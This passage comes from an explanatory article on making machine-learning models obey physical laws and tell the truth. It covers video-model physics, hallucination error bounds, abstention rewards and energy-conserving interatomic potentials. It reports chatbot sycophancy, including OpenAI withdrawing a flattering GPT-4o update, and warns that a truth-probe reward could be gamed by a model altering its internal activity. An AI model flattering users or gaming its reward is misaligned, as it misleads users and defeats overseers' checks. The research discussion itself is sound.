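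The second result is not very surprising, because over a short time step a planet's next position is a fixed combination of its last two positions plus a term proportional to the force. A network given only those two positions can hardly predict well without computing the force. The ellipse-fitting network made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise, so a developer who compared the two on familiar orbits would choose the one that doesn't compute forces. If a second star passed by, the orbit would no longer be an ellipse and that network's predictions would fail. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would cope with unfamiliar situations. But their simulations always contained the same single sun, so nothing in training would have taught even their force-based network to include the pull of a second star.

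### Rewarding realistic falls

Developers of large video models can't choose footage as freely as Kang and colleagues did, so they often try to add physics in post-training. In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) studied the single task of turning a picture of an object in mid-air into a video of it falling. They filmed 361 real drops for the test, hanging each object from a thin wire and starting the clip at the moment of release. Eight existing models, including OpenAI's Sora, did badly. In many of their videos the object hung in the air, and in some it rose.

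The researchers then fine-tuned an open model, Open-Sora, on simulated drops. About 5,000 two-second videos were enough for the full benefit, but the same training did not give comparable results when it started from random weights. In a second stage, they trained the model with rewards that each compared a generated video with the simulator's video of the same drop. One reward compared the objects' outlines, another their motion from frame to frame, and another their depth in the scene. In the table, path error is the average distance between the object's centre in the generated video and in the correct one. Overlap is the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

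| Open-Sora | Path error, real drops | Overlap, real drops | Path error, simulated drops of new objects | Overlap, simulated drops of new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.175 | 0.069 | 0.130 | 0.034 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.076 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.129 |
| With outline reward | 0.075 | 0.142 | 0.032 | 0.145 |
| With motion reward | 0.067 | 0.136 | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| With depth reward | 0.067 | 0.129 | 0.022 | 0.096 |

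Most of the gain came from fine-tuning. Each reward improved roughly what it measured, but sometimes made other measures worse. The motion reward gave the most accurate paths but almost halved the overlap for new simulated objects. The best overlap on real drops was only 0.142, so the generated object was still mostly in the wrong place or the wrong shape.

The gains carried over to new objects better than to new geometry. Accuracy fell when objects dropped from heights or at distances from the camera that were absent from the training videos. A single picture does not determine the scale of the scene, so several fall times are possible, and the model did not generate them in the right proportions.

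*What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) applies verifiable rewards to Newton's laws. A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes by a fixed rule, without asking people which video looks better. For example, the program might track a falling object and reward constant acceleration. This would require no correct video for comparison, but a ball that never moves would also earn the reward, because its acceleration is always zero. A developer would have to add a second condition, such as a minimum distance fallen.

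A video model can score well on some measures of accuracy even when its objects barely move. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten video models with simulations of everyday interactions, such as a book sliding into a can. A video that only repeated the first frame beat all ten on standard measures of visual similarity. A post-trained model called PhysRVG came closest of the ten to the correct object positions, yet its objects barely moved and its gravity errors were the largest. It had lower friction errors than the model it was built on, but higher errors in gravity and speed. Two other post-trained models also improved on some quantities and not on others.

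Li, Zhang and colleagues got better results from broader data. They simulated 20 types of interaction with varying gravity, friction and starting speed, rendered 72,000 videos, and kept some types out of training. Fine-tuning reduced the errors in all three quantities, including on the excluded types, and the improvement carried over to real videos. Kang and colleagues likewise found that new combinations become easier as the training data become more varied.

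Fine-tuned models still fail under other changes. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) tested what happened when the ground was removed from under the objects, which had never happened in training. A fine-tuned version of Cosmos, a large video model, often left the objects hanging in the air, and when several objects approached each other, it merged them into one before they touched. In the paper's own model, which stores the scene as explicit three-dimensional data, the objects fell. The researchers had an interest in their own method doing better, but a floating object is easy to recognize as an error.

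### From training cases to new ones

A low training loss does not limit what a model does with inputs it was not trained on. Suppose a network has to return the speed v of a ball that rolls without friction, and the training videos contain the speeds 1, 2, 3 and 4. The rule "return v" has zero loss. So does the rule v + (v − 1)(v − 2)(v − 3)(v − 4), which returns 29 for a speed of 5. A physics penalty computed at the same four speeds is also zero for both rules, so it cannot distinguish them. The developer can compute the penalty at more speeds without collecting more data, but only at finitely many. In practice, training tends to favour smooth rules, which helps to explain why the models of Kang and colleagues could fill narrow gaps in the training data. This tendency is not a guarantee, and it did not make the models accurate outside the training range.

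A developer can still get a statistical guarantee by testing the finished model on fresh cases. If 1,000 random cases contain no violation, the violation rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The guarantee covers only cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, and it allows an occasional violation of any size. The first limit is serious in robotics, where developers use video models to train robot controllers and predict their performance (Mei, Yin and colleagues, *Robotic Video World Models*, 2026). Each new controller moves the robot differently, so it may create situations that the earlier test cases don't represent.

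To cover such situations, the developer has to assume a limit on how fast the residual can change. If the residual is 0.01 at a tested speed and changes by at most 2 per unit of speed, it is at most 0.11 at a speed 0.05 away. The bound one unit away is 2.01, which is useless if the speeds are only 1 to 4. The limit also has to hold for the whole network, and training does not ensure this.

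## Training a language model to say only what is true

There is no equation for truth whose residual could be added to the loss, so developers who want a truthful language model have to train it on true text or have someone grade its answers. Even a base model trained only on true text can make errors, and Kalai and colleagues prove that its error rate depends on how hard it is to tell valid statements from wrong ones.

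### Writing is at least as hard as judging

The proof turns the language model into a classifier. A model assigns a probability to every text, so a program can label a text "valid" if its probability is above some cutoff and "error" otherwise. If this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also write many falsehoods:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of plausible but wrong ones, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. The left side, err, is the probability that the model writes something in E. The term err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the classifier's error rate on a test in which half the texts come from the training distribution and half are picked at random from E. The cutoff is 1/|E|, and δ is the difference between the total probability of the texts above the cutoff under the model and their total probability in the training distribution.

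The proof counts the classifier's mistakes on each side of the cutoff. Each false text above the cutoff makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the cutoff, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Let r be their total probability in the training distribution, so they add r/2 to err_iiv. The training distribution contains nothing false, so r is also its total probability below the cutoff, and the model's total there is at least r − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total, because there are at most |V| of them and none has a probability above 1/|E|. False texts must therefore account for at least r − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the contributions from both sides of the cutoff gives the inequality.

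For example, suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half the test. δ is zero. If the right date is the only valid answer, then by the inequality the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The true rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

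The inequality is useful because researchers already understand why classifiers fail. Some fail because the model cannot represent the distinction. Trigram models, common in the 1980s, predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model completes "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He" from the words "out of" alone, so if the two sentences are equally common, it chooses the wrong pronoun at least half the time. Classifiers also fail when the facts follow no pattern.

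### Facts that appear once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint, describes a test in which an open-source model was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

A model can't work out a birthday from other birthdays, so it has to have seen the date. How often it will meet a person it has never seen can be estimated from the training data with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the examples in a large sample occur only once, then the next example has a probability of about 20% of being new. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive an error floor for facts without a pattern. With s as the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, N as the number of examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the following holds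 with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For s = 0.20, N = 100 million and δ = 0, this gives 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 0.18. The model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong, although every birthday in its training data is correct. With 1 million examples the minimum error rate drops to about 8%, and with 10,000 the formula gives a negative number, which sets no minimum. The minimums are smaller because the samples are too small for a firm conclusion, and they do not show that models trained on less data make fewer errors.

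The supplement by Kalai and colleagues explains why no training method gets below the floor while δ stays at zero. The trained model doesn't depend on the birthdays it never saw, so they can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training, and no algorithm can guess them better than chance. The supplement also describes a model that comes close to the floor. It memorizes every birthday in the data and guesses uniformly for everyone else, except that it abstains at the same rate as in the training data. In the example above, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

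For facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, s is close to zero and the floor disappears. As expected, models rarely get capitals wrong. But they invent book and article references even though, as Kalai and colleagues note, most publications appear in several places. The researchers suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a catalogue.

### Abstaining breaks the floor

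The floor contains −δ, so a large δ lowers it. Suppose the memorizing model answers "I don't know" for every birthday it has not seen, and that the training data contain no abstentions. The model makes no errors, but for about 20% of the questions it gives a probability of 1 to a response that never occurs in the data. That makes δ about 0.20, which cancels the floor.

Pretraining produces a small δ, which is a weak form of calibration. If the texts above the cutoff had too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce the cross-entropy, so the training would not have reached a minimum. The floor therefore applies to base models. Post-training can raise δ. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same proof, Vempala (2025) sees no reason in principle why post-training could not reduce errors to zero. He points to OpenAI's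 own measurements, in which post-training reduced both hallucination and calibration.

Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent falsehoods. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it assigns to statements absent from its training data. They assume that few of these statements are true and that nothing in the data makes one more likely to be true than another. If at most one unseen statement in a thousand is true, then with 95% probability at least 98% of the innovation rate goes to false statements, whether or not the model is calibrated and however large its training set is. Under these assumptions, a model is guaranteed to avoid falsehoods only if it never produces a statement absent from its training data.

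The second assumption is much too strong for language in general. "1932 was the year the bridge opened" may be absent from the training data, but training on "The bridge opened in 1932" gives a model good grounds to treat it as true. The definition of truth is also unusual, since a statement counts as a fact only if the source of the training data can produce it. Das and Srivastava tested their result on simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, with people and four language models judging whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs that failed closely followed the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because a text can look like a review and still be false. Limits that apply to every model come from computability theory. The theorem does describe facts like birthdays well, and a model must have seen such a fact, look it up or abstain.

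### Why post-training does not stop the guessing

Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. An abstention scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by these scores, which favours models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench grades answers from 1 to 10, and an unhelpful response such as "I don't know" may receive a 3 or 4, less than the 5 or 6 given to a fair response that contains hallucinations.

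Exams for people often solve this problem by deducting points for errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering has an expected score of

q − L(1 − q)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0, the expected score from guessing is positive when the probability q of being correct is greater than t = L/(1 + L). With no penalty the threshold is 0, so a guess with any chance of being correct raises the expected score. The threshold is 50% with L = 1, 75% with L = 3 and 90% with L = 9.

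A fixed penalty doesn't suit every question, because a wrong elevator capacity is more dangerous than a wrong acronym. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. In February 2026 they tried this on the SimpleQA questions with four frontier models. They also tested a simple method of reducing hallucination, in which a model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. The arrows in the table lead from the model alone to the model with this check. Under the rule L = 0, the model used the check to choose the better answer instead of abstaining.

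| Model | Correct, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Score, L = 0 stated | Score, L = 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a stated rule, the check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who selects by accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the check improved every score.

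Stating a scoring rule in the question can greatly change how often a model abstains. When GPT-5-mini, the cautious model in the earlier comparison with o4-mini, was told that errors carried no penalty, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so abstaining had mostly prevented errors.

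The experiment used models that were already trained and changed only their instructions and scoring. Developers would plausibly build more truthful models if leaderboards used open rubrics, but the experiment did not test this. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be for them.

### Rewarding correct answers and abstentions

Developers can use the same scores as rewards in training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of post-training on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They trained it on questions from one benchmark and tested it on four. The table gives the averages when the model had to answer from memory.

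| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only instructions | 32.1% | 14.8% | 53.1% |
| Imitating correct answers | 24.8% | 0.0% | 75.2% |
| Imitating, with "I don't know" where the model lacks the answer | 19.9% | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Human feedback | 20.7% | 21.5% | 57.8% |
| Reward of +1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 36.7% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| Reward of +1 if correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 31.0% | 48.5% | 20.5% |

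Training the model to imitate correct answers made it less truthful. Training a model to give an answer it doesn't know also trains it to make specific claims without any basis. Human feedback, which favours the answers people prefer, also increased the errors slightly, but it reduced them from 54.1% to 49.6% when the researchers supplied documents with each question.

The last two rows differ only in the reward for abstaining. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. If both receive −1, neither is above average and the model learns nothing. If the abstention receives 0, it is above the average of −0.5, so the model learns to abstain. On a set of questions that hardly any method answered correctly, the model trained with a reward of 0 for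 abstaining abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the other 15.5%. Models trained only for accuracy were wrong on nearly all of them.

Rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer mean L = 1, so an ideal model would answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which move the threshold to 25% and 75%. With documents supplied, the error rate was 26.9% at the 25% threshold, 19.4% at 50% and 15.8% at 75%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% increased abstentions by 9.7 percentage points, which replaced 6.1 points of correct answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones. About 63% of the lost answers were therefore right, as expected if the model withheld answers it was 50% to 75% sure of. The change from 25% to 50% fits less well, since only about 13% of the lost answers were right. Each setting was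 a separate training run, so the comparison is rough.

Raising the penalty L, like raising the weight λ in a physics-informed loss, reduces violations, but no finite value removes them all. Unlike a physical model, which must return a field, a language model can always abstain.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that models trained with the +1, 0 and −1 reward sometimes ended up abstaining on every question. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers, so abstentions get the highest reward in the group. Once the model only abstains, all rewards within a group are equal and learning stops. Even when training with this reward did not collapse completely, Qwen 2.5 7B abstained on 83.0% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and answered only 11.9% correctly.

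Gao and colleagues change the reward according to whether the model appears able to answer the question. If at least one response in the group is correct, abstaining is penalized as much as an error. If none is correct, abstaining earns a reward of +1. To keep the model from abstaining too often early in training, they first train it partly with a reward for correct answers alone. On Natural Questions, a Llama model trained this way answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% wrongly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% when trained with the fixed reward.

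The new model was thus more useful but less truthful. Its reward counts a question as known if even one response is correct, which can happen by luck. If the model is right 10% of the time and gives eight responses, there is a 57% chance that at least one is correct, in which case training penalizes it for abstaining. A user for whom an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good should still prefer this model, since about 60% of its additional answers are right. If an error does three times as much harm (L = 3), the fixed reward would be better.

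Abstention carries over to new subjects better than the physical skills of video models do, though the training method matters. Gao and colleagues trained only on Natural Questions, yet their method cut errors on biomedical questions from 43.9% to 9.5%. When Wei and colleagues tested their models on school mathematics, the model trained to imitate "I don't know" abstained on 91.3% of the problems, while the one trained with the three-part reward answered 84.6% correctly, slightly more than before its training. Error rates depend heavily on the setup. With the same fixed reward, the same Llama model had an error rate of 11.5% on Natural Questions in one paper and 30.9% in the other, where it was trained on different questions.

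### Adjusting to the user's threshold

Each of these rewards builds one threshold into the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains a model to follow a threshold given in the prompt. It reports that an earlier attempt failed to make a model behave differently at different thresholds.

Another option is to have the model state its confidence and let a program decide whether to show the answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward for this by averaging over all thresholds. A version of the calculation is short. Let a correct answer score 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. If the model states a confidence c, the program shows the answer for thresholds below c and abstains above it. For a model that is right with probability q, the average score over all thresholds between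 0 and 1 is

c · q + (1 − c²)/2

The expected score is highest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its probability of being right, q. If the model is right 70% of the time, stating a confidence of 0.7 scores 0.745 on average, while stating full confidence scores 0.70.

*CalibraRL* (2026), which trains models to answer from supplied documents or abstain, measures confidence by the average probability of the tokens in the answer. This takes little compute, but a high average can hide one uncertain word. In "The bridge opened in 1932", the first four words might have a probability of 0.98 each and the year only 0.40. The average is 0.86, even though the model is more likely than not to be wrong about the year, the only fact in the sentence.

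### The grader's mistakes

A reward depends on whether the grader accepts an answer, and the grader can be wrong. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and one in five wrong ones, and the model gets +1 for an accepted answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a rejected answer. A model that maximizes its expected reward should then answer whenever it is more than 37.5% sure, whereas with a perfect grader the threshold would be 50%. If the grader always accepts a particular error, the model learns to repeat that error with full confidence.

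Language models do much of the grading, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these models sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. Wei and colleagues checked their results with three language models as judges and got error rates of 18.2%, 19.4% and 20.2%. The agreement shows that the result does not depend on errors particular to one judge, but it does not rule out errors common to all three, and models trained on similar text may well share some.

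Human graders can also reward sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five leading chatbots across four kinds of task. In the human comparisons that developers use for training, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Sometimes they preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company later listed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the likely causes.

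Some researchers try to bypass the grader by reading the network's internal activity. A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts from this activity whether the sentence being processed is true. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained such probes on labelled sentences, and the probes were 71% to 83% accurate, depending on the model. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used no labels. They searched for a pattern of activity that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, since exactly one of them is true. Their probe was 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers, and it stayed accurate when a misleading prompt made the models answer wrongly.

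Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, then tested both kinds of probe and found that they failed to generalize in basic ways. Probes trained on plain statements did badly on negated versions of the same statements, which suggests that they had learned something that only correlates with truth in the training sentences. Requiring consistency between a statement and its negation is also too weak, because other properties, such as "the user believes this", can satisfy it.

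Even a perfect probe would detect only what the model believes, so it would classify a misprinted year as true if the model had learned it. Using a probe as a reward adds the risk that the model will raise its reward by changing the activity the probe reads instead of by saying true things.

### The errors a threshold permits

If training works perfectly and a model answers only when its chance of being right is at least t, then on average at most a fraction 1 − t of its answers will be wrong, or 25% for L = 3. This bound holds for questions on which the model judges its chances correctly, and "right" means right according to the grader. It does not guarantee that any single answer is right.

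Actual models don't reliably meet even this standard. In the open-rubric experiment, all four frontier models scored below zero without the consistency check at stated penalties of 3 and 9. This means that more than a quarter of each model's answers were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than a tenth at a penalty of 9. The models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

As with physical simulations, a developer can test the finished model on new questions and bound its error rate for questions drawn in the same way, provided the grading is correct. Training can make false answers very rare, but it can't guarantee that every answer is true, because the network ordinarily gives every token a probability above zero.

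## Building a conservation law into the network

Training makes violations rarer but cannot rule them out. If a law follows from how the network computes its output, the network obeys it for every input, including inputs unlike its training data. The three main ways to achieve this are to add a final layer that calculates one output from the others so that a budget balances, to have the network output an energy and derive the forces from it, and to use only layers whose outputs rotate when their inputs rotate.

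### Closing a budget

Suppose a network predicts how 10 kilograms of water divide into vapour, liquid and ice. An ordinary network outputs three numbers, which may add up to 10.2. A network with a budget-closing layer outputs only the vapour and the liquid, and the layer computes

ice = 10 − vapour − liquid

The three amounts add up to 10 whatever the first two are, so the law holds for every input, even before training.

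In *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019) built conservation laws into a network that replaces the cloud calculations in a climate model. The network receives 304 numbers describing a column of air and predicts more than 200 others, such as the heating at each of 30 heights. Four linear equations express the conservation of energy, water, heat radiation and sunlight. The trainable part of the network produces all but four of the outputs, and fixed layers solve the equations for the other four. For example, the sunlight absorbed at the ground is the sunlight entering at the top minus what the air absorbs on the way down.

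The finished network violated the four laws by about a billionth of a percent, and its mean squared error was within 3% of the best unconstrained network's. The researchers also tried adding penalties to the loss. Giving the laws more weight reduced the violations but increased the prediction error. Climate simulations need this precision because they run for a long time, and a small spurious source of energy can outweigh the effect of greenhouse gases.

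A closing layer moves errors between outputs instead of removing them. If the vapour and the liquid are each 0.1 kilograms too high, the ice is 0.2 kilograms too low. Beucler and colleagues found larger errors in whichever outputs they computed as remainders, and corrected this by giving those outputs more weight in the loss. The remainder can also be physically impossible even though the budget balances. If the vapour and liquid add up to 10.3 kilograms, the layer returns −0.3 kilograms of ice.

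### Forces from an energy

Chemists simulate molecules by computing the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny step and repeating. Calculating the forces with quantum mechanics is slow, so many chemists now use a trained network called a machine-learned interatomic potential. A long simulation at a fixed temperature also works as a sampler, since it should visit each arrangement of the atoms as often as that arrangement would occur in nature.

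The network can predict the forces directly, or it can output a single number, the energy E, from which the program derives the forces:

F = −∂E/∂x

If the atoms move with velocities v, these forces add kinetic energy at the rate F · v, while E changes at the rate (∂E/∂x) · v = −F · v. The two rates cancel, so the total energy stays constant. The proof requires E to be smooth but does not require it to be accurate, so it also covers badly trained networks and unfamiliar molecules.

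A network that predicts forces directly may produce forces that don't come from any energy function. In a plane, a force (Fₓ, Fᵧ) can come from an energy E only if ∂Fₓ/∂y = ∂Fᵧ/∂x, because both sides equal −∂²E/∂x∂y. The force field k(−y, x) fails this test because the left side is −k and the right side is k. On a counterclockwise path around a circle of radius 1, this force has size k and always points in the direction of travel, so each circuit of length 2π adds 2πk units of energy. For k = 0.01, that is about 0.063 units per circuit and about 63 after 1,000 circuits.

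An average force error would not reveal the problem, because it measures only the size of the errors. The errors 0.01 · (x, y) and 0.01 · (−y, x) are equally large at every point, but the first points straight outward and does no work on a particle moving round the circle.

The energy grows even faster if the particle can leave the circle. Suppose a spring of stiffness 1 holds a particle of mass 1 in orbit, and a network adds the error 0.01 · (−y, x) to the spring's force. The orbit widens, which makes the error larger, and the energy doubles about every 11 circuits. A particle circling the other way loses energy at first, but any slight disturbance adds some motion in the first direction, which grows and eventually dominates.

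Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, use the same idea for systems described by positions q and momenta p. Their network outputs one number H, which plays the role of the total energy, and the program derives the motion from Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

H then changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero. For a frictionless mass on a spring, an ordinary network predicted a path that spiralled inward as if there were friction, while the Hamiltonian network's path stayed on a circle.

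### Layers that rotate with their input

Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces along with it. The simplest way to build this into a network is to compute the energy only from the distances between atoms. A rotation R does not change these distances, so E(Rx) = E(x), and the forces derived from E rotate with the molecule. Reflections don't change the distances either, so a molecule and its mirror image get the same energy.

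Many networks also pass vectors from layer to layer. Each layer f must then satisfy f(Rx) = R f(x), a property called equivariance. A stack of such layers is also equivariant, because g(f(Rx)) = g(R f(x)) = R g(f(x)). *ILMlip* (2026) describes an interatomic potential of this type and reports that, in a check of the code, the energy stayed the same under rotation to within 10⁻¹¹.

These symmetries also imply conservation laws. If moving all atoms by the same amount does not change the energy, the forces add up to zero and total momentum stays constant. Likewise, if rotating an isolated molecule does not change its energy, its angular momentum stays constant. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) point out in *The dark side of the forces* that direct-force networks lack these guarantees even when their layers are equivariant, so a program has to subtract the net force and torque.

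A designer can also build in the wrong symmetry. A generator that treats mirror images alike produces left-handed and right-handed versions of a molecule equally often, but living cells use one version of most amino acids almost exclusively.

### Simulations with direct forces

Several well-known models, including GemNet, ORB and Equiformer, predict forces directly. This avoids the extra pass through the network that computes the gradient of the energy. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) notes that direct-force models sometimes have lower test errors, perhaps because they can fit the forces and the energy separately.

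Bigi and colleagues trained two versions of a network called PET on liquid water, one with gradient forces and one with direct forces. The direct version took 8.6 milliseconds per step for 192 atoms, compared with 19.4 for the gradient version, but its force error was about 30% higher. They then ran simulations in which the total energy should have stayed constant. The temperature fluctuated around its starting value with gradient forces, but rose by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second) with direct forces. In simulations with ORB, which had not been trained on this water dataset, the water heated up about ten times faster than with direct-force PET.

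The researchers measured how much of each model's forces did not come from an energy, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Direct PET scored 0.004 and ORB 0.015. The spring with k = 0.01 would score 0.01, so even this small a part is enough to make a simulation overheat.

A thermostat, which adds or removes heat during the simulation, did not solve the problem. A strong thermostat acting on each atom separately kept the temperature close to its target but slowed diffusion about fivefold, so the simulation had to run longer and the speed advantage disappeared. A gentler one, which rescales all velocities together, kept ORB's average temperature at 301 kelvin for a target of 300, but the hydrogen atoms were at 336 kelvin and the oxygen atoms at 230.

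Bigi and colleagues recommend a hybrid network that provides both direct forces and gradient forces. The simulation uses the direct forces at every step and regularly corrects for their difference from the gradient forces. The table gives their results for water.

| Gradient forces computed | Time per step, relative to direct forces | Simulation at constant energy |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 1.92 | Stable |
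| Every 4 steps | 1.45 | Stable |
| Every 8 steps | 1.18 | Stable |
| Every 16 steps | 1.04 | Temperature drifts |
| Never | 1.00 | Temperature drifts |

Correcting every 8 steps kept most of the speed, and the results were nearly indistinguishable from those obtained with gradient forces at every step. However, the proof of energy conservation does not cover the hybrid, because most of its steps use forces that are not the gradient of an energy. Its stability has been shown only by experiment and depends on the interval between corrections, since drift appeared at 16 steps.

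Direct forces can also speed up training without weakening the guarantee, as long as the finished model uses only gradient forces. Bigi and colleagues trained a network on direct forces first and then fine-tuned it on gradient forces, matching the accuracy of ordinary gradient training in about a third of the time. *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025) reports a 40% reduction in training time from the same approach.

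### Can large models learn the law by themselves?

A perfectly accurate model of the forces would conserve energy, so Bigi and colleagues expected the problem to lessen as models and datasets grew. Later results only partly support this.

In *How simple can you go?*, Eissler, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on about 30 million molecular structures without building in rotational symmetry or energy conservation. They note that the AlphaFold project had already removed equivariant layers, which build in rotational symmetry, from its protein-structure model. The transformer's force errors were lower than those of two equivariant networks. In simulations of hydrocarbon chains with one to eight carbon atoms, it nearly conserved energy for some of the small molecules, but larger ones gained energy until the simulation became unstable.

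Rounding errors caused part of the instability. With 64-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic, six of the eight molecules stayed stable. All eight stayed stable when the program also rotated the molecule randomly before each step and rotated the predicted forces back. The random rotations keep errors tied to a particular orientation from accumulating, but the forces still don't derive from an energy function.

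*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) compared 64 pretrained models using tests that give a score of 1 for no violation and a score closer to 0 as the violation grows. The conservation test stretches a bond and compares the force with the change in energy. The reflection test checks for a stress that a crystal's mirror symmetry forbids.

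| Model | Built in | Rotation | Reflection | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 | Rotation, reflection, gradient forces | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DPA-4-Pro | Rotation, gradient forces | 0.994 | 0.035 | 0.999 |
| PET-OAM-XL | Gradient forces | 0.000 | 0.301 | 0.997 |
| ORB-v3, gradient | Gradient forces | 0.000 | 0.422 | 0.823 |
| ORB-v3, direct | None of these | 0.000 | 0.079 | 0.208 |

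The models do well on the laws built into them and badly on the others. The two ORB models share the same underlying network, so the difference between their conservation scores, 0.208 for the direct-force version and 0.823 for the gradient version, is mostly due to how they compute forces. The gradient version probably falls short of 1 partly because of rounding. The 0.208 was the best conservation score of any direct-force model, and some scored about 0.01. A low symmetry score does not mean a model is useless, because the scale is strict and a residual of 0.01 scores almost zero.

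Newer designs can conserve energy less well than older ones. *Equivariant Spherical Transformer for Efficient Molecular Modeling* (2025) compares its direct-force network with an earlier Equiformer on crystals. On the scale from 0 to 1 that Bigi and colleagues used, the departure from conservation was 0.464 for the new network and 0.258 for the Equiformer.

Large models learn rotational symmetry more easily than energy conservation. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate that about 20,000 rotated copies of a structure would teach a network rotational symmetry, and that reflection needs only one mirrored copy. They know of no simple equivalent for energy conservation, which depends on how the forces change from one arrangement to the next. A structure with 30 atoms has 90 coordinates and therefore 4,005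 pairs of derivatives that must match. Training could in principle penalize mismatches, but this takes too much computation in practice.

Their 730-million-parameter model, which has no built-in rotational symmetry, matched the best equivariant models on a standard materials benchmark. But direct-force models with equal or better test errors often did worse in applications, so the researchers recommend direct forces mainly for pretraining or in combination with gradient forces.

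They also describe a case in which exact symmetry causes a problem. At low temperature, one cubic arrangement of titanium atoms is unstable, but its symmetry makes all the forces cancel. If a search for a stable arrangement starts there and uses an equivariant network, the atoms never move. PET's small symmetry errors pushed them out of the cubic arrangement and towards a more stable one. This is a weak argument against built-in symmetry, because the exact forces also cancel in the cubic arrangement, and the user can move the atoms slightly before starting the search.

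### Conserving the wrong energy

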